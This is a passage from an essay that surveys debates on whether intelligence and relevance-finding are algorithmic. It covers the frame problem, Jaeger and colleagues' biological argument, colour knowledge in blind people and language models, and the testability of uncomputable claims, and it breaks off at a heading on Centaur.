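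In 1984 Dennett illustrated this with robots that have to fetch a spare battery from a room containing a bomb. The first robot knows that the battery and the bomb are on the same wagon, but it pulls the wagon out without inferring that the bomb will come too. The second works through the consequences of its actions, and the bomb explodes just after it has proved that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The third sorts consequences into relevant and irrelevant ones, and is still ignoring thousands of irrelevant ones when its time runs out.

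The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, describe Fodor's version as the loosest and grandest of many reinterpretations and warn against taking it too seriously, though they think his underlying concerns deserve an answer. Lormand considers the philosophers' objections only superficially related to the original problem. The two problems need separate solutions, because a robot could have a perfect rule about what stays the same and still spend all its time applying it to irrelevant things, such as the walls.

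### Dreyfus on rules and context

Hubert Dreyfus had already raised the wider difficulty in 1965, and he developed it in his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*. He attacked the kind of artificial intelligence that Newell and Simon practised, in which programmers store facts as symbols and write explicit rules for using them.

One of his arguments concerns how people apply rules. A driver should stop at a red light, but perhaps not if the light is broken or a police officer is waving traffic on. A rule that covers these exceptions will have exceptions of its own. If people always needed a further rule to decide when to apply a rule, they would never act, so at some point they must act without one.

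Dreyfus also argued that nobody can turn a context into a list of facts, because each fact is significant only against a background that the list leaves out. He discussed the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel's sentence "The box was in the pen", in which "pen" means a child's playpen. A programmer could give a computer the fact that boxes are usually bigger than writing pens. But readers also have to recognise that size is relevant here, and they would have to reconsider what "pen" means if the sentence appeared in a story about a giant.

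Drawing on the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, Dreyfus described skill as a direct response to a situation. A learner driver may change gear at a speed the instructor has named, but an experienced driver changes gear without thinking about speed. Dreyfus believed that the expert no longer follows the rule, even unconsciously.

This was a strong criticism of programs made of explicit rules, but it is weaker against the view that thinking is some kind of computation. Even if the driver follows no rule about gears, a program could describe exactly how her neurons produce the movement, and Chalmers's theory requires only that. Dreyfus recognised that neural networks, which learn from examples, avoid some of his objections, but he doubted that a network would generalise as people do unless it had needs, desires and a body like theirs. More recent critics have built on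 this doubt.

### The case against algorithms

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, extend the problem to every organism and every program, including programs that learn. They adopt the statistician Leonard Savage's distinction between small and large worlds. Chess is a small world, because its rules fix the pieces, the moves and what counts as winning. A rabbit in a field lives in a large world, where useful clues may be rare or misleading and new situations keep arising. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

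1. Organisms live in a large world, where most problems are ill-defined.
2. An algorithm works only on a well-defined problem, with a goal, a range of possible solutions and a set of permitted steps.
3. Nobody can list in advance the features of a large world that might matter, and the features that do matter have no common property.
4. Choosing the range of solutions by another search requires a range for that search too, and so on without end.
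5. So turning an ill-defined problem into a well-defined one is not an algorithmic process (from 2, 3 and 4).
6. Organisms turn ill-defined problems into well-defined ones all the time.
7. So algorithms cannot completely capture what organisms do (from 5 and 6).

To support step 3, Jaeger and colleagues point out that water is like syrup to a paramecium, a single-celled organism that has to drill through it, but thin to a porpoise. What matters about the water depends on the organism and what it is doing. They compare relevance with biological fitness, since no trait makes an organism fit in every environment. They think the features of a large world follow no pattern that a few axioms could specify. This is a greater difficulty than infinity, because mathematicians can specify some infinite spaces with a few axioms.

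Step 4 is also meant to cover rules of thumb. Herbert Simon argued that people with limited time rely on these because they cannot search for the best solution. For example, a cook who runs out of sugar while making a cake might follow the rule "use something similar". Salt looks much like sugar but would ruin the cake, so the rule helps only a cook who already knows which similarities matter.

Jaeger and colleagues compare their conclusion with Gödel's theorems. The comparison is loose, since Gödel gave a proof about exactly defined systems and they have no similar proof about organisms. They also concede that algorithms can partly imitate the process, and deny only that an algorithm could capture all of it.

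### Self-maintenance as the source of goals

Their explanation of how organisms succeed starts from goals. If nothing is good or bad for a system, nothing in its surroundings can be relevant to it. They think organisms have goals of their own because they build and maintain themselves.

In a living cell, enzymes speed up the reactions that make the cell's materials, including more enzymes. These reactions also supply the membrane, which controls what enters and leaves, preserving the conditions the enzymes need. Biologists call this mutual dependence organisational closure. *Genealogies of organizational closure* (Rubin, Roli and colleagues, 2026) traces the history of the idea. A candle flame also keeps itself going for a while, but it does not make its own wax. Because a cell dies if it stops repairing itself, it has a minimal standard of good and bad, by which whatever keeps it going is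 good for it.

A bacterium that swims towards sugar and away from a toxin counts as acting by this standard, though it intends nothing. If the sugar and the toxin are in the same place, its responses conflict. When it moves, it meets new opportunities and dangers that change what it should do next. According to Jaeger and colleagues, an organism's goals, possible actions and opportunities continually shape one another in this way. Machines have only the goals that people give them. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, uses the same contrast to argue that artificial "agents" are not really agents.

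Self-maintenance is a plausible origin for goals such as finding food, but it explains less about why people risk their lives to climb mountains. Jaeger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has fully worked out how the drive to survive relates to other standards of good and bad.

Jaeger and colleagues take much of their biology from the theorist Robert Rosen, who described an organism as a system that produces all its own producers. Rosen claimed that no algorithmic model can capture such a system completely. But in 2009 Matteo Mossio and colleagues showed how to simulate Rosen's model in Church's lambda calculus, which can compute exactly what Turing machines can. Jaeger and colleagues accept this result but say the real issue is whether life can be formalised, not whether it is computable. The parts of a cell must physically build one another, and none can start alone, whereas two functions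 in a program can refer to each other in the written code.

That difference between a cell and a program is real, but it shows only that running the program does not produce a living cell, just as simulating a storm does not make anything wet. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) sides with Rosen and maintains that anything short of the relevant physical process itself is simulation. Even if this is true, a description of the process could still include every fact about how it works.

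The theory is also hard to reconcile with Jaeger and colleagues' insistence that it requires no new physical laws. If known laws govern every molecule in a bacterium and its surroundings, and a computer could calculate their effects accurately enough, then a large enough simulation would show the bacterium turning towards sugar much as a real one does. Jaeger and colleagues would have to deny that such a calculation is possible, and they do conclude that the physical Church–Turing thesis is false if their argument is right. That thesis remains open, but they do not identify any step in a cell's chemistry that a computer could not calculate.

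### The uses of a cup and the digits of pi

In *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) had earlier based a similar argument on affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that things present to an agent. A cup is for drinking, but it can also hold pens, trap a spider or help someone draw a circle. Roli and colleagues argue that nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, so no algorithm can deal with them. They conclude that true artificial general intelligence is impossible on any system equivalent to a Turing machine, even one that controls a robot.

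Roli and colleagues use a puzzle from the coffee room of a mathematics department to show that people can switch between different ways of looking at a problem. They do not think algorithmic search can fully explain this ability. The puzzle looks like algebra, but the solution is to count the closed loops in the printed digits. An 8 has two loops and a 0, 6 or 9 has one, so 8096 would count as 5.

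A program that received the digits only as quantities could never find this solution, because its input would not include their shapes. But a program that received a picture of the page could find it, since counting loops in a shape is a routine calculation. People also need to see the digits to solve the puzzle. The puzzle shows that the form of the input can determine whether a person or a program can find a solution.

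Saariluoma and Rauterberg (2016), in *Turing's Error-revised*, attribute the problem to mathematical language. In mathematics, every subset of a set is as good as any other, so nothing marks some members as relevant. Nothing in 3 + 4 = 7 indicates whether the sum is about carrots or tomatoes. They also argue that a machine can calculate ever more digits of pi but cannot determine how many are enough.

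The example of pi suggests an answer, because mathematics can express which digits matter for a given purpose. Ten decimal places are enough to calculate the Earth's circumference from its diameter to within a millimetre, and a program given the required accuracy can work this out. Mathematics does not supply the purpose, but neither does natural language. Saariluoma and Rauterberg trace human judgements of relevance to inborn needs that evolved over many generations. If so, the important difference between people and machines is where their needs come from, which has little to do with the limits of mathematical notation. Saariluoma and Rauterberg also grant that many AI systems work well in the real world, but they say this is because people have defined what is relevant for those systems.

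### Features that nobody can list

Step 3 of Jaeger's argument may be true of programmers but not of programs. A very short program can do things its author could not foresee. For example, a program can take any positive whole number, halve it if it is even or triple it and add 1 if it is odd, and then repeat this with each result. Starting from 27, the numbers climb as high as 9,232 before reaching 1 after 111 steps. Nobody knows whether every starting number eventually leads to 1.

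In *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, Azadi (2025) connects this kind of unpredictability with agency. Azadi models an agent as a computational system with internal states, inputs, actions and a goal, and claims to prove that some questions about a truly autonomous agent's future behaviour are undecidable, meaning that no general method can answer them. Often the only way to find out what such an agent will do is to run the whole process.

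Azadi defines an autonomous agent as one that has internal states that do not depend only on its present input, uses them to generate actions, and can both sense and change its surroundings. A robot vacuum cleaner that remembers which way it last turned seems to meet these conditions, but it may be easy to predict. To get undecidability, Azadi also makes a strong assumption that the agent can achieve arbitrary goals, including completing any computation that a Turing machine could complete. Few organisms are so versatile. Undecidability also arises for any general-purpose computer with unlimited memory, so it does not distinguish agents from other systems. Even if agency does involve this kind of unpredictability, that is no reason to place it beyond computation, because Azadi's agents are already computational systems.

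Programs can discover useful features that nobody listed for them. The designers of earlier chess programs had specified by hand that features such as king safety and pawn structure mattered. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess from the rules and games against itself, without any such list, and beat one of the best of these programs. Jaeger and colleagues can fairly answer that chess is a small world, in which the rules and the goal are fixed in advance.

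A rule can also cover a larger world with too many features to list. Imagine an animal with 20 sensors, each either on or off, which together can form about a million patterns. For this animal, a feature of the world is any way of dividing these patterns into those that have the feature and those that lack it. The number of possible features has more than 300,000 digits, but this definition covers them all, and a program could generate and test them one at a time. Real animals have far more sensors, and the order of their signals matters too, but the same kind of definition would work for them. It leaves out features that never affect an animal's signals, but those cannot guide what the animal does.

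Testing every feature would take far too long, so a practical program needs a bias towards the promising ones. Finding this bias is the problem of making learning tractable, which van Rooij and colleagues tried and failed to prove unsolvable for human behaviour. The need for a bias is no reason to think that relevance is impossible to formalise.

The lack of a property common to everything relevant is not a serious obstacle either. Keys that open doors have no shape in common, but anyone can find the right key for a door by trying each one in the lock. Relevance may likewise be a relation between a feature, a situation and a goal, which a program can test even though no feature is relevant everywhere. Jaeger and colleagues' own comparison of relevance with fitness supports this. Evolution produces traits that suit their environment by generating variations and keeping those that work, and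 programmers have long used the same method to solve problems.

### Where the regress stops

Organisms act, so something must stop the regress in step 4 for them. In a bacterium, it stops with inherited receptors that respond to only some chemicals, so the bacterium does not have to search for what to notice. According to Jaeger and colleagues, it can distinguish good from bad because of trial and error over countless generations of its ancestors. Designers or training could similarly give a program its first selection of what to notice, and the program could then learn to make others.

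Jaeger and colleagues reject this solution for machines. They argue that a program with several ways of framing a problem, and rules for choosing among them, merely has one larger frame that someone supplied from outside. They say the same about learning. In reinforcement learning, a program adjusts its behaviour to increase a reward, but people decide what earns the reward.

Jaeger and colleagues are right that most machines get their goals from their designers, but a bacterium did not choose its receptors either. Suppose engineers built a microscopic swimmer with a bacterium's receptors, its means of swimming, and the same connections between them. It would approach the same sugars and avoid the same toxins, even though engineers had determined what it responds to. Jaeger and colleagues could reply that sugar matters to the bacterium, which will die without it, and does not matter to the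 swimmer in this way. This may be a good reason to deny that the swimmer is an agent, but it does not show that the swimmer cannot pick out the same things as the bacterium.

A related dispute in the informal online discussion *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world* concerns the claim that AI systems have no actions that come from the "historicity of internal organization". One commenter reads this phrase as an obscure way of saying "memory", and points out that language models have plenty of memory in the numbers they learn during training. The objection works if having a history just means that the past has changed how a system behaves. But Roli and colleagues mean the organisation of a system that makes and repairs itself, and language models do not make or repair themselves.

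In 2012 Jaeger's co-author John Vervaeke and other colleagues proposed a theory of relevance that is easier to turn into a program. On this theory, people constantly balance competing strategies, such as exploring new options and exploiting familiar ones. Jaeger and colleagues object that the theory takes an agent's goals for granted and treats the balancing itself as an algorithm. *Realize What Matters* (2026) builds on this algorithmic treatment, turning the theory into computational principles for organising large amounts of information. If a program based on these principles selected relevant information well, it would show that an algorithm can do much of the selecting once it has a task, but it would not explain where the task came from.

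### Observations that could decide the matter

Comparing robots with animals could test the claim about abilities. Engineers would build a robot with general-purpose senses and a general way of learning, and record everything they built in and everything it learned in training. They would then put it in surroundings they had not prepared it for and compare it with animals equally new to the place. The robot would succeed if it started using features of the place that nothing in its design or training had singled out, as a crow might learn to use a piece of wire. Tests of AI systems on unfamiliar tasks partly replicate this experiment, but people usually define the task.

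Jaeger's position would gain support if robots kept falling short of animals by about the same amount, however much engineers broadened the robots' senses and training. If the gap closed, it would be hard to argue that algorithms lack an ability that animals have. For the test to be fair, Jaeger and colleagues would have to say in advance what would count as going beyond a supplied frame. If they answered every success by saying that the frame must already have contained the solution, no observation could count against their claim.

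*A Matter of Time* raises a similar concern about theories that treat agency as a basic feature of life without specifying what evidence would count for or against this. The paper agrees that living things produce and maintain their own organisation, but tries to describe this formally, representing an organism as a network of probabilities that change with its history and circumstances. It also distinguishes a system that regenerates itself from one that anticipates the future and adjusts how it interacts with its surroundings, and proposes measurable signs of each. The proposals are provisional, and nobody has yet built a fully autonomous cell from scratch. But if these proposals work, a formal theory will be able to describe self-maintenance.

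Another experiment could test whether self-maintenance affects the ability to notice what is relevant. Engineers could give two robots the same sensors, learning program, training and rewards for success. One would have to find its own energy and repair its own parts or stop working for good, while people would keep the other running whatever it did. If the first robot became much better at noticing new things that mattered to a task, this would be evidence that self-maintenance contributes to the ability. If they did equally well, self-maintenance might still explain why organisms have goals, but a machine would not need it to work out what is relevant to a goal that someone else had given it.

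## Experiments on knowing colour without seeing it

Researchers cannot recreate the case of Mary, the scientist raised in a black-and-white room, but they can study people and machines in partly similar positions. People blind from birth hear about colours all their lives, language models learn about colour mainly from text, and a few people have recently gained a kind of colour vision they never had before. None of them has Mary's complete physical knowledge of colour vision. The studies therefore measure how much of what sighted people know about colour can be learned without sight, but they cannot test whether complete knowledge would be enough.

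### What blind people know

The philosopher John Locke thought that people could know very little about colour without seeing it. He argued that a blind person might learn to say that marigolds are yellow and still suppose that yellow was a texture. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, cite much evidence against him. For example, Kelli, a blind four-year-old, knew that people can perceive colour only with their eyes. Blind adults know that red is like orange and unlike blue. Many also know that colours form a circle, according to the *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts.

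Kim and her colleagues tested the limits of such knowledge. Twenty adults blind from birth and 20 sighted adults of similar age and education sorted cards with the names of 30 animals, in braille or print, into piles by shape, then by skin texture, then by colour. For every pair of animals, the researchers calculated the share of each group that put the two in the same pile, then correlated the groups' results. A correlation of 1 would mean that the groups ranked the pairs identically, and 0 that their rankings were unrelated. The correlation was 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and only 0.35 for colour. Sighted people made a pile of white animals (polar bear, sheep, swan) and a pile of pink ones (pig, flamingo), but the blind group's sorting showed no such piles.

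This is odd, because colour was the easiest of the three to put into words. Sighted people labelled their colour piles "white" or "pink", while their labels for shapes were long and varied from person to person. If blind people learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on colour.

Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer how an animal looks from what kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that a robin is a bird can work out that it has wings and feathers. The blind participants' mistakes fit this explanation. Half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe has the most different shape, most blind people chose the giraffe, the only mammal, while most sighted people chose the parrot. Inference is sometimes more accurate than sight. More blind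 than sighted people correctly said that sharks have scales, which are too fine to see easily. But inference helps little with colour, since being a bear or a bird doesn't make an animal white.

The experiment does not completely rule out a Lockean explanation. A sighted person who hears that polar bears are white can connect the word with a remembered colour, whereas a blind person can connect it only with other words and may forget the fact sooner. Animals may also be a poor test case, because people in industrial societies have little contact with them. Blind adults may agree more with sighted people about the colours of fruit and vegetables.

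Whatever the explanation for their low score on colour, the blind participants lacked facts that anybody could have told them, such as "polar bears are white". Their score is therefore not evidence of knowledge that cannot be put into words.

Two later studies from Marina Bedny's group at Johns Hopkins University instead examined what people understand about why objects have the colours they do. Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021), in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, tested 20 blind and 19 sighted people. The blind participants agreed less with one another about the colours of particular objects. But both groups judged that two bananas, or two stop signs, would probably be the same colour and that two cars might well differ. They made similar judgements about invented objects, which nobody could have described to them beforehand.

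*Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 19 blind and 59 sighted adults guessed how many colours each of 60 manufactured objects has. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual, and having many colours serves a purpose for only one object in each pair. A blind person's answers correlated with the average of a sighted group at 0.59, compared with 0.72 for a sighted person's answers. The two groups' explanations differed more. A sighted participant said of fairy-tale books, "The ones we own are colorful." A blind participant reasoned that the books are for children and that colours grab a child's attention.

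Blind people do not always use what they know about colour. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an earlier study in which most blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruit and vegetables but ignored colour when sorting them into groups. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people who lost their sight early also think red is heavier than yellow, but less strongly than sighted people do.

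### Colour similarity in language models

A language model, a program that learns to predict text, can answer the same questions about colour as a person. *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) used models from OpenAI's GPT series to estimate how much information about perception language contains. The human data came from an earlier published experiment in which people judged the similarity of 14 colours. The researchers gave each model pairs of these colours as hex codes, the six-character codes that web designers use, and asked it to rate the similarity of each pair from 0 to 1.

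A hex code states how much red, green and blue light a screen should emit. For example, #FF0000 means full red with no green or blue. The model therefore receives something like Mary's information, a physical specification of the light, and has to rate how similar two colours look to people. GPT-4's ratings correlated with the human ones at 0.89. When the researchers plotted the colours so that those GPT-4 rated as similar lay close together, the colours formed a colour wheel. The correlation was similar for musical pitch (0.92) but much lower for taste, where the best model reached 0.54.

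The models also named 330 colours, choosing from a list of 15 names. Russian has separate basic words for dark and light blue, and GPT-4 made this distinction when the researchers asked in Russian, although the hex codes were the same as in English. Its naming still matched people's less closely than the correlations suggest. On an index where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means chance agreement, GPT-4 scored 0.59 against English speakers, while two experiments with people scored 0.73 or more against each other. GPT-4 called 46 of the colours turquoise, a name people mostly used for only 15.

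The figure of 0.89 warrants caution. The older human data may have been in the models' training text, and every prompt included three real human ratings as examples. GPT-4 had also trained on images, though Marjieh and colleagues doubt that this explains its success, because GPT-4 improved on earlier models about as much for pitch and taste as for colour. Finally, a simple formula applied to the three numbers in a hex code might do nearly as well.

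In *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (2023), Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues tested that last possibility with a larger set of 93 colours and ratings from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red-green colour blindness. They also tested two GPT models and two standard ways of calculating the distance between colours: RGB, which uses the amounts of red, green and blue light, and LAB, which adjusts the distances to fit human vision better.

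They also used a stricter comparison than correlation. Suppose two people each write down the distances between the same 93 towns, but leave out the names and list the towns in different orders. We could try to work out which town is which by looking for the pairing that makes the two sets of distances agree best. Kawakita and colleagues did this with colours. Let D(*i*, *j*) be how different people find colours *i* and *j*, and D′(*k*, *l*) how different the model rates colours *k* and *l*. A computer searches for the pairing probabilities Γ that make this total as small as possible:

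Σ (D(*i*, *j*) − D′(*k*, *l*))² × Γ(*i*, *k*) × Γ(*j*, *l*)

Γ(*i*, *k*) represents the probability that colour *i* in the human data corresponds to colour *k* in the model's data. The search uses no colour names or codes. The researchers look at the labels only afterwards, to count how many colours the search matched correctly. Guessing would get about one right.

| Compared with people with typical colour vision | Correlation | Colours paired correctly, out of 93 |
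|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 85 |
| LAB distances | 0.71 | 4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11 |
| RGB distances | 0.60 | 5 |
| People with red-green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7 |

GPT-4 does only slightly better than the LAB formula on correlation, but the pairing test separates them completely, so GPT-4 was not just applying either formula. It had a detailed pattern of human colour similarities, although in this experiment it received only text. When the researchers showed a version of GPT-4 patches of colour instead of codes, it did slightly worse.

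The result also bears on Rapaport's two drivers, who agree about traffic lights although one driver's red may look like the other's green. If swapping reds and greens throughout the 93 colours left all the distances unchanged, the search could not have distinguished the correct pairing from the swapped one. It found the correct pairing for nearly all the colours, so human colour similarities are too asymmetrical for an exact swap. We could probably detect a driver with swapped experiences by asking her to rate the similarity of enough pairs of colours. But the test could not detect a driver whose experiences were entirely unlike ours but stood in the same relations to one another, or a driver who gave the same ratings with no experiences at all.

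### Ratings of words by sense and movement

Tests on colour may make language models look better than they are, because people write about colour so much. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared models' ratings of about 4,442 English words with human ratings from two existing collections. In one, 829 people had rated words on features such as how emotional or concrete they are. In the other, 3,500 people had rated how strongly they experience what a word names through each sense and through moving different parts of the body. A football, for example, should score high for vision and for the legs. The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini.

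The models matched people best on features that involve neither the senses nor movement, less well on sensory features, and least well on features related to movement. Models trained on images as well as text came closer to people on the visual ratings. Xu, Peng and colleagues take these results as a sign that language alone is a limited source of human concepts.

Some of this gap may come from missing information that more text or better training could supply. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) finds that larger models rate words more as people do, though differences remain. GPT-4, for instance, often gave the highest possible rating for vision. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a study in which training a model further on some of the human ratings substantially improved its other ratings. That training only added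 data, so a model seems unlikely to need a body to rate how much a football involves the legs.

*The Grounding Gap* (2026) reports that language models also anchor the meaning of abstract concepts differently from people. Rating tasks may make models look more human than they are, because the researcher has already chosen the scale. A model might correctly rate how strongly a concept involves some feature, yet not mention that feature unprompted. This would resemble the case of the blind participants who knew the colours of fruit but did not sort by them.

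### Seeing a colour for the first time

In other experiments, researchers give people a colour experience they have never had and study what changes. The human eye has three types of cone, the cells that make colour vision possible. Each type responds best to long, medium or short wavelengths, but their ranges overlap, so any natural light that excites the medium-wavelength (M) cones also excites at least one of the other types. The brain therefore normally never receives a signal from M cones alone.

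Fong, Doyle and colleagues (2025), in *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale*, aimed tiny doses of laser light at thousands of individual cones. When they targeted only the M cones, their five subjects saw a colour that the team named "olo". The subjects described it as a blue-green more saturated (purer and more intense) than any they knew. They could match it to the purest ordinary light of a similar hue only after adding white light to olo to make it paler, so olo lies outside the range of colours that people can normally see. Some of the laser light still reached neighbouring cones, so nobody has yet seen the colour that stimulating M cones alone would produce.

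The subjects could now see a colour that no screen or paint can show, compare it with others, and recognise it in images and videos. Three of them had co-written the study, so they knew in advance which cones the laser would excite and roughly where the colour should lie. In this respect they were more like Mary than most people are. But unlike Mary, who has seen no colours, they had seen blue-greens all their lives.

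From their description, a reader who knows ordinary blue-green learns which colours olo resembles and how it differs from them. Most readers would probably say they still don't know exactly how it looks. We can't determine from the colour-matching data whether the subjects know a further fact that readers don't, or have only had an experience that readers haven't.

People with achromatopsia are closer to Mary's position. They have no working cones from birth and see only in shades of grey, as Knut Nordby did. A fault in one of two genes causes most cases, and doctors have tried to correct it by injecting the space under the retina with a harmless virus that carries a working copy of the gene.

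*A demonstration of cone function plasticity after gene therapy in achromatopsia* followed four patients aged 10 to 15. The researchers showed them patterns that only cones could detect, recorded activity in the visual cortex with a brain scanner, and tested what they could see. They compared the results with those of nine untreated patients and 28 people with normal sight. After treatment, two of the four had clear new cone signals in the visual cortex, arranged in an orderly map of the visual field, and their measured vision also improved. Their brains could use cone signals even after ten years or more without them.

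Seeing cone-only patterns differs from seeing red, however, and there is little evidence about colour itself. *Gene Therapy for Achromatopsia*, a 2024 review, describes a trial with 23 patients in which six showed some improvement in colour vision, 11 of 20 became less sensitive to bright light, and 21 of 23 gave more favourable answers to questions about how their sight affected their lives. One patient reported telling colours apart better. A researcher can check this ability by asking the patient to pick out the odd colour in a row. It is harder to establish whether the patient also discovered what colours look like, because the treatment gave most patients little colour vision to report on, and the trials measured safety and eyesight, not what patients could have worked out beforehand.

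If a future treatment gave a vision scientist with achromatopsia normal colour vision, and she looked at a tomato and exclaimed, "So that's what red looks like!", this would confirm that Jackson described Mary's reaction correctly. It would not settle what the scientist had gained, because the theories that Mary gains an ability, acquaintance with red or a new concept all predict a reaction like this.

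### Structure and experience

Colour has a structure that people can describe. Red is closer to orange than to green, bananas are usually yellow, and manufacturers make stop signs the same colour for a reason. Blind people learn much of this from language and inference, and GPT-4 reproduced most of the similarities among 93 colours. We can measure how much of the structure a learner has acquired.

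No such measurement shows whether the learner also has the experience. Similarity ratings record how answers relate to one another, so anything whose answers relate in the same way gets the same score. In Kawakita and colleagues' study, GPT-4 matched people with typical colour vision on 85 colours, while red-green colour-blind people matched them on seven. If the score measured experience, GPT-4's experience of colour would be much closer to normal than that of colour-blind people, though they plainly see blues and yellows and there is no independent reason to think that GPT-4 sees anything.

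Asking the learner directly is not much better. Hauptman and colleagues gave their questions about manufactured objects to a version of GPT-4 they describe as trained only on text. (Marjieh and colleagues, and Xu, Peng and colleagues, treat GPT-4 as having learned from images too.) Its guesses correlated with those of blind and sighted people at about 0.5. When Hauptman and colleagues asked why it had chosen its number for instruction manuals, its answer began, "Most I've seen usually have a base color". If the model was trained only on text, it had never seen a manual and had instead learned how people who have seen manuals talk.

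Whether a lack of colour experience limits intelligent performance depends on the task. If a newspaper needs five map colours that let readers easily tell neighbouring regions apart, a blind designer or a program can choose them well from a table of how similar colours look to people. To find out what colour a shirt is, the designer also needs a sensor, such as a phone that names the colour in front of its camera, but the phone need not experience anything. Lacking an experience need not affect performance on any task that depends only on knowing how things relate to one another and having access to the world.

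A critic could reply that some tasks depend on more than facts about colour. The best support for this in these studies is the finding that blind people may know an object's colour without using it to sort. But colour is of little practical use to blind people, so they may not be in the habit of attending to it. A better experiment would first teach blind volunteers the colours of the 30 animals until they sorted them as sighted people do. It would then set new problems that use the same facts, such as which animals would be hardest to spot in snow, and give the volunteers as much practice with such problems as sighted people have had. If the volunteers caught up, the original difference came from information and habit. If they still did worse despite knowing every relevant fact, the critic would have some evidence that seeing colours contributes something to thinking about them that the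 facts do not. Researchers would still have to rule out differences between blind and sighted brains that are unrelated to experience.

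## Comparing models with people and nervous systems

The colour studies compared people with programs on a single subject. Other researchers try to predict human choices across much of psychology, or simulate an animal's nervous system neuron by neuron. All their models fall short somewhere, but data alone can give only limited support to a critic who concludes from this that intelligence contains something no formal model can capture.

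### What a finite record can show

Suppose someone claims that a sealed box solves the halting problem, which no Turing machine can do. We give it 1,000 programs, and it correctly identifies which of them eventually stop. An ordinary computer could produce the same answers from a stored list of 1,000 bits, one for each program, so the test doesn't show that the box does anything uncomputable. The computer could even work from less information. Given only the number of programs that stop, it could run them all side by side until that many had stopped, and the rest would be the ones that never do.

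Every finite record of behaviour has this limitation. A table like Block's could in principle contain everything a person says and does in a lifetime. It would explain nothing, but because such a table is possible, no record can prove that its source is uncomputable. The logician Martin Davis, who wrote *Why there is no such discipline as hypercomputation*, made the same point about sequences of numbers. ("Hypercomputation" means computing what no Turing machine can.)

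Careful testing can make a stored table less likely. Leitsch, Schachner and Svozil (2007), in *How to acknowledge hypercomputation?*, suggest giving the box problems with known proofs and timing its answers. If it got everything right and took no longer over problems with long proofs, it would seem to work differently from a program that searches for proofs. They accept that this would not verify the claim, though one wrong answer could refute it. The timing is weak evidence because looking up a stored answer also takes about the same time for every problem.

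A tester can sometimes check an ability she lacks. Leitsch and colleagues give the example of two large networks of dots and lines. The tester can't tell whether they are the same network drawn in two ways, but the box indicates that they differ. She secretly picks one, redraws it with the dots shuffled, and has the box identify which network it came from. If the two were the same, the box would have an even chance of being right each time, and about one chance in a million of being right 20 times in a row. Twenty correct answers in a row would therefore make her almost certain that the networks differ, but they wouldn't show whether a program could have done as well.

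A claim that some process is uncomputable therefore needs support from physics, such as the law of collapse that Penrose hopes for, or from a theory of the mechanism. Kelly and Schulte (1995), in *The Computable Testability of Theories Making Uncomputable Predictions*, prove that a computer can sometimes refute such a theory even though it cannot work out the theory's predictions and compare them with the data.

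A hypothetical source goes through every statement of arithmetic and announces whether it is true. When it announces that some number has a certain property, it also names the smallest such number. No program could predict all the announcements, but a program could check them against one another. If the source denies that any number has a property and later announces that 7 has it, one of the announcements is wrong. Any false announcement eventually leads to a conflict of this kind or to an error in simple arithmetic. So a computer will eventually discover if the source is ever wrong, but no finite number of announcements will prove that it is always right.

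Even a well-supported physical theory about what a device can compute might not settle whether to believe a particular answer from that device. *Re: The Myth of Hypercomputation*, a post on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics, describes a hypothetical case in which a physical theory predicts that a device solves the halting problem. The device indicates that the standard axioms of set theory never lead to a contradiction. Someone who distrusts those axioms could reply that this answer refutes the physical theory.

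Comparisons between models and people are still useful because they can refute a particular model and reveal a shortfall that persists as models improve.

### The noise ceiling

People do not respond in the same way every time, so no model can predict their behaviour perfectly. The noise ceiling is the best score any model could reach, given how much the behaviour varies on repetition. Suppose researchers ask people to rate the same pictures several times, and find from the inconsistencies that no model could explain more than 0.80 of the variance, a measure of how much the ratings differ. A model that explains 0.60 has captured 75 per cent (0.60 ÷ 0.80) of what any model could. A better model could explain at most another 0.20, because the remaining 0.20 is noise.

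The ceiling depends on what the researchers record. If some people rate pictures differently when they are tired, and nobody records tiredness, its effect counts as noise. Recording it would raise the ceiling.

Researchers can also estimate the ceiling on prediction without repeating trials, by training a very flexible program on many responses and measuring how well it predicts what people do. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) describe a study of this kind in which Kuperwajs and colleagues trained neural networks on 82.8 million moves by 1.2 million players of a four-in-a-row game. The networks' predictions revealed systematic failures in a simpler model of how people search for moves.

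This method is good for improving theories, but it could not reveal human behavior that no program can predict, because the flexible program would miss it too and the researchers would count it as noise. A ceiling measured by repetition could reveal such behavior, provided that people repeated it consistently.

### Centaur's predictions

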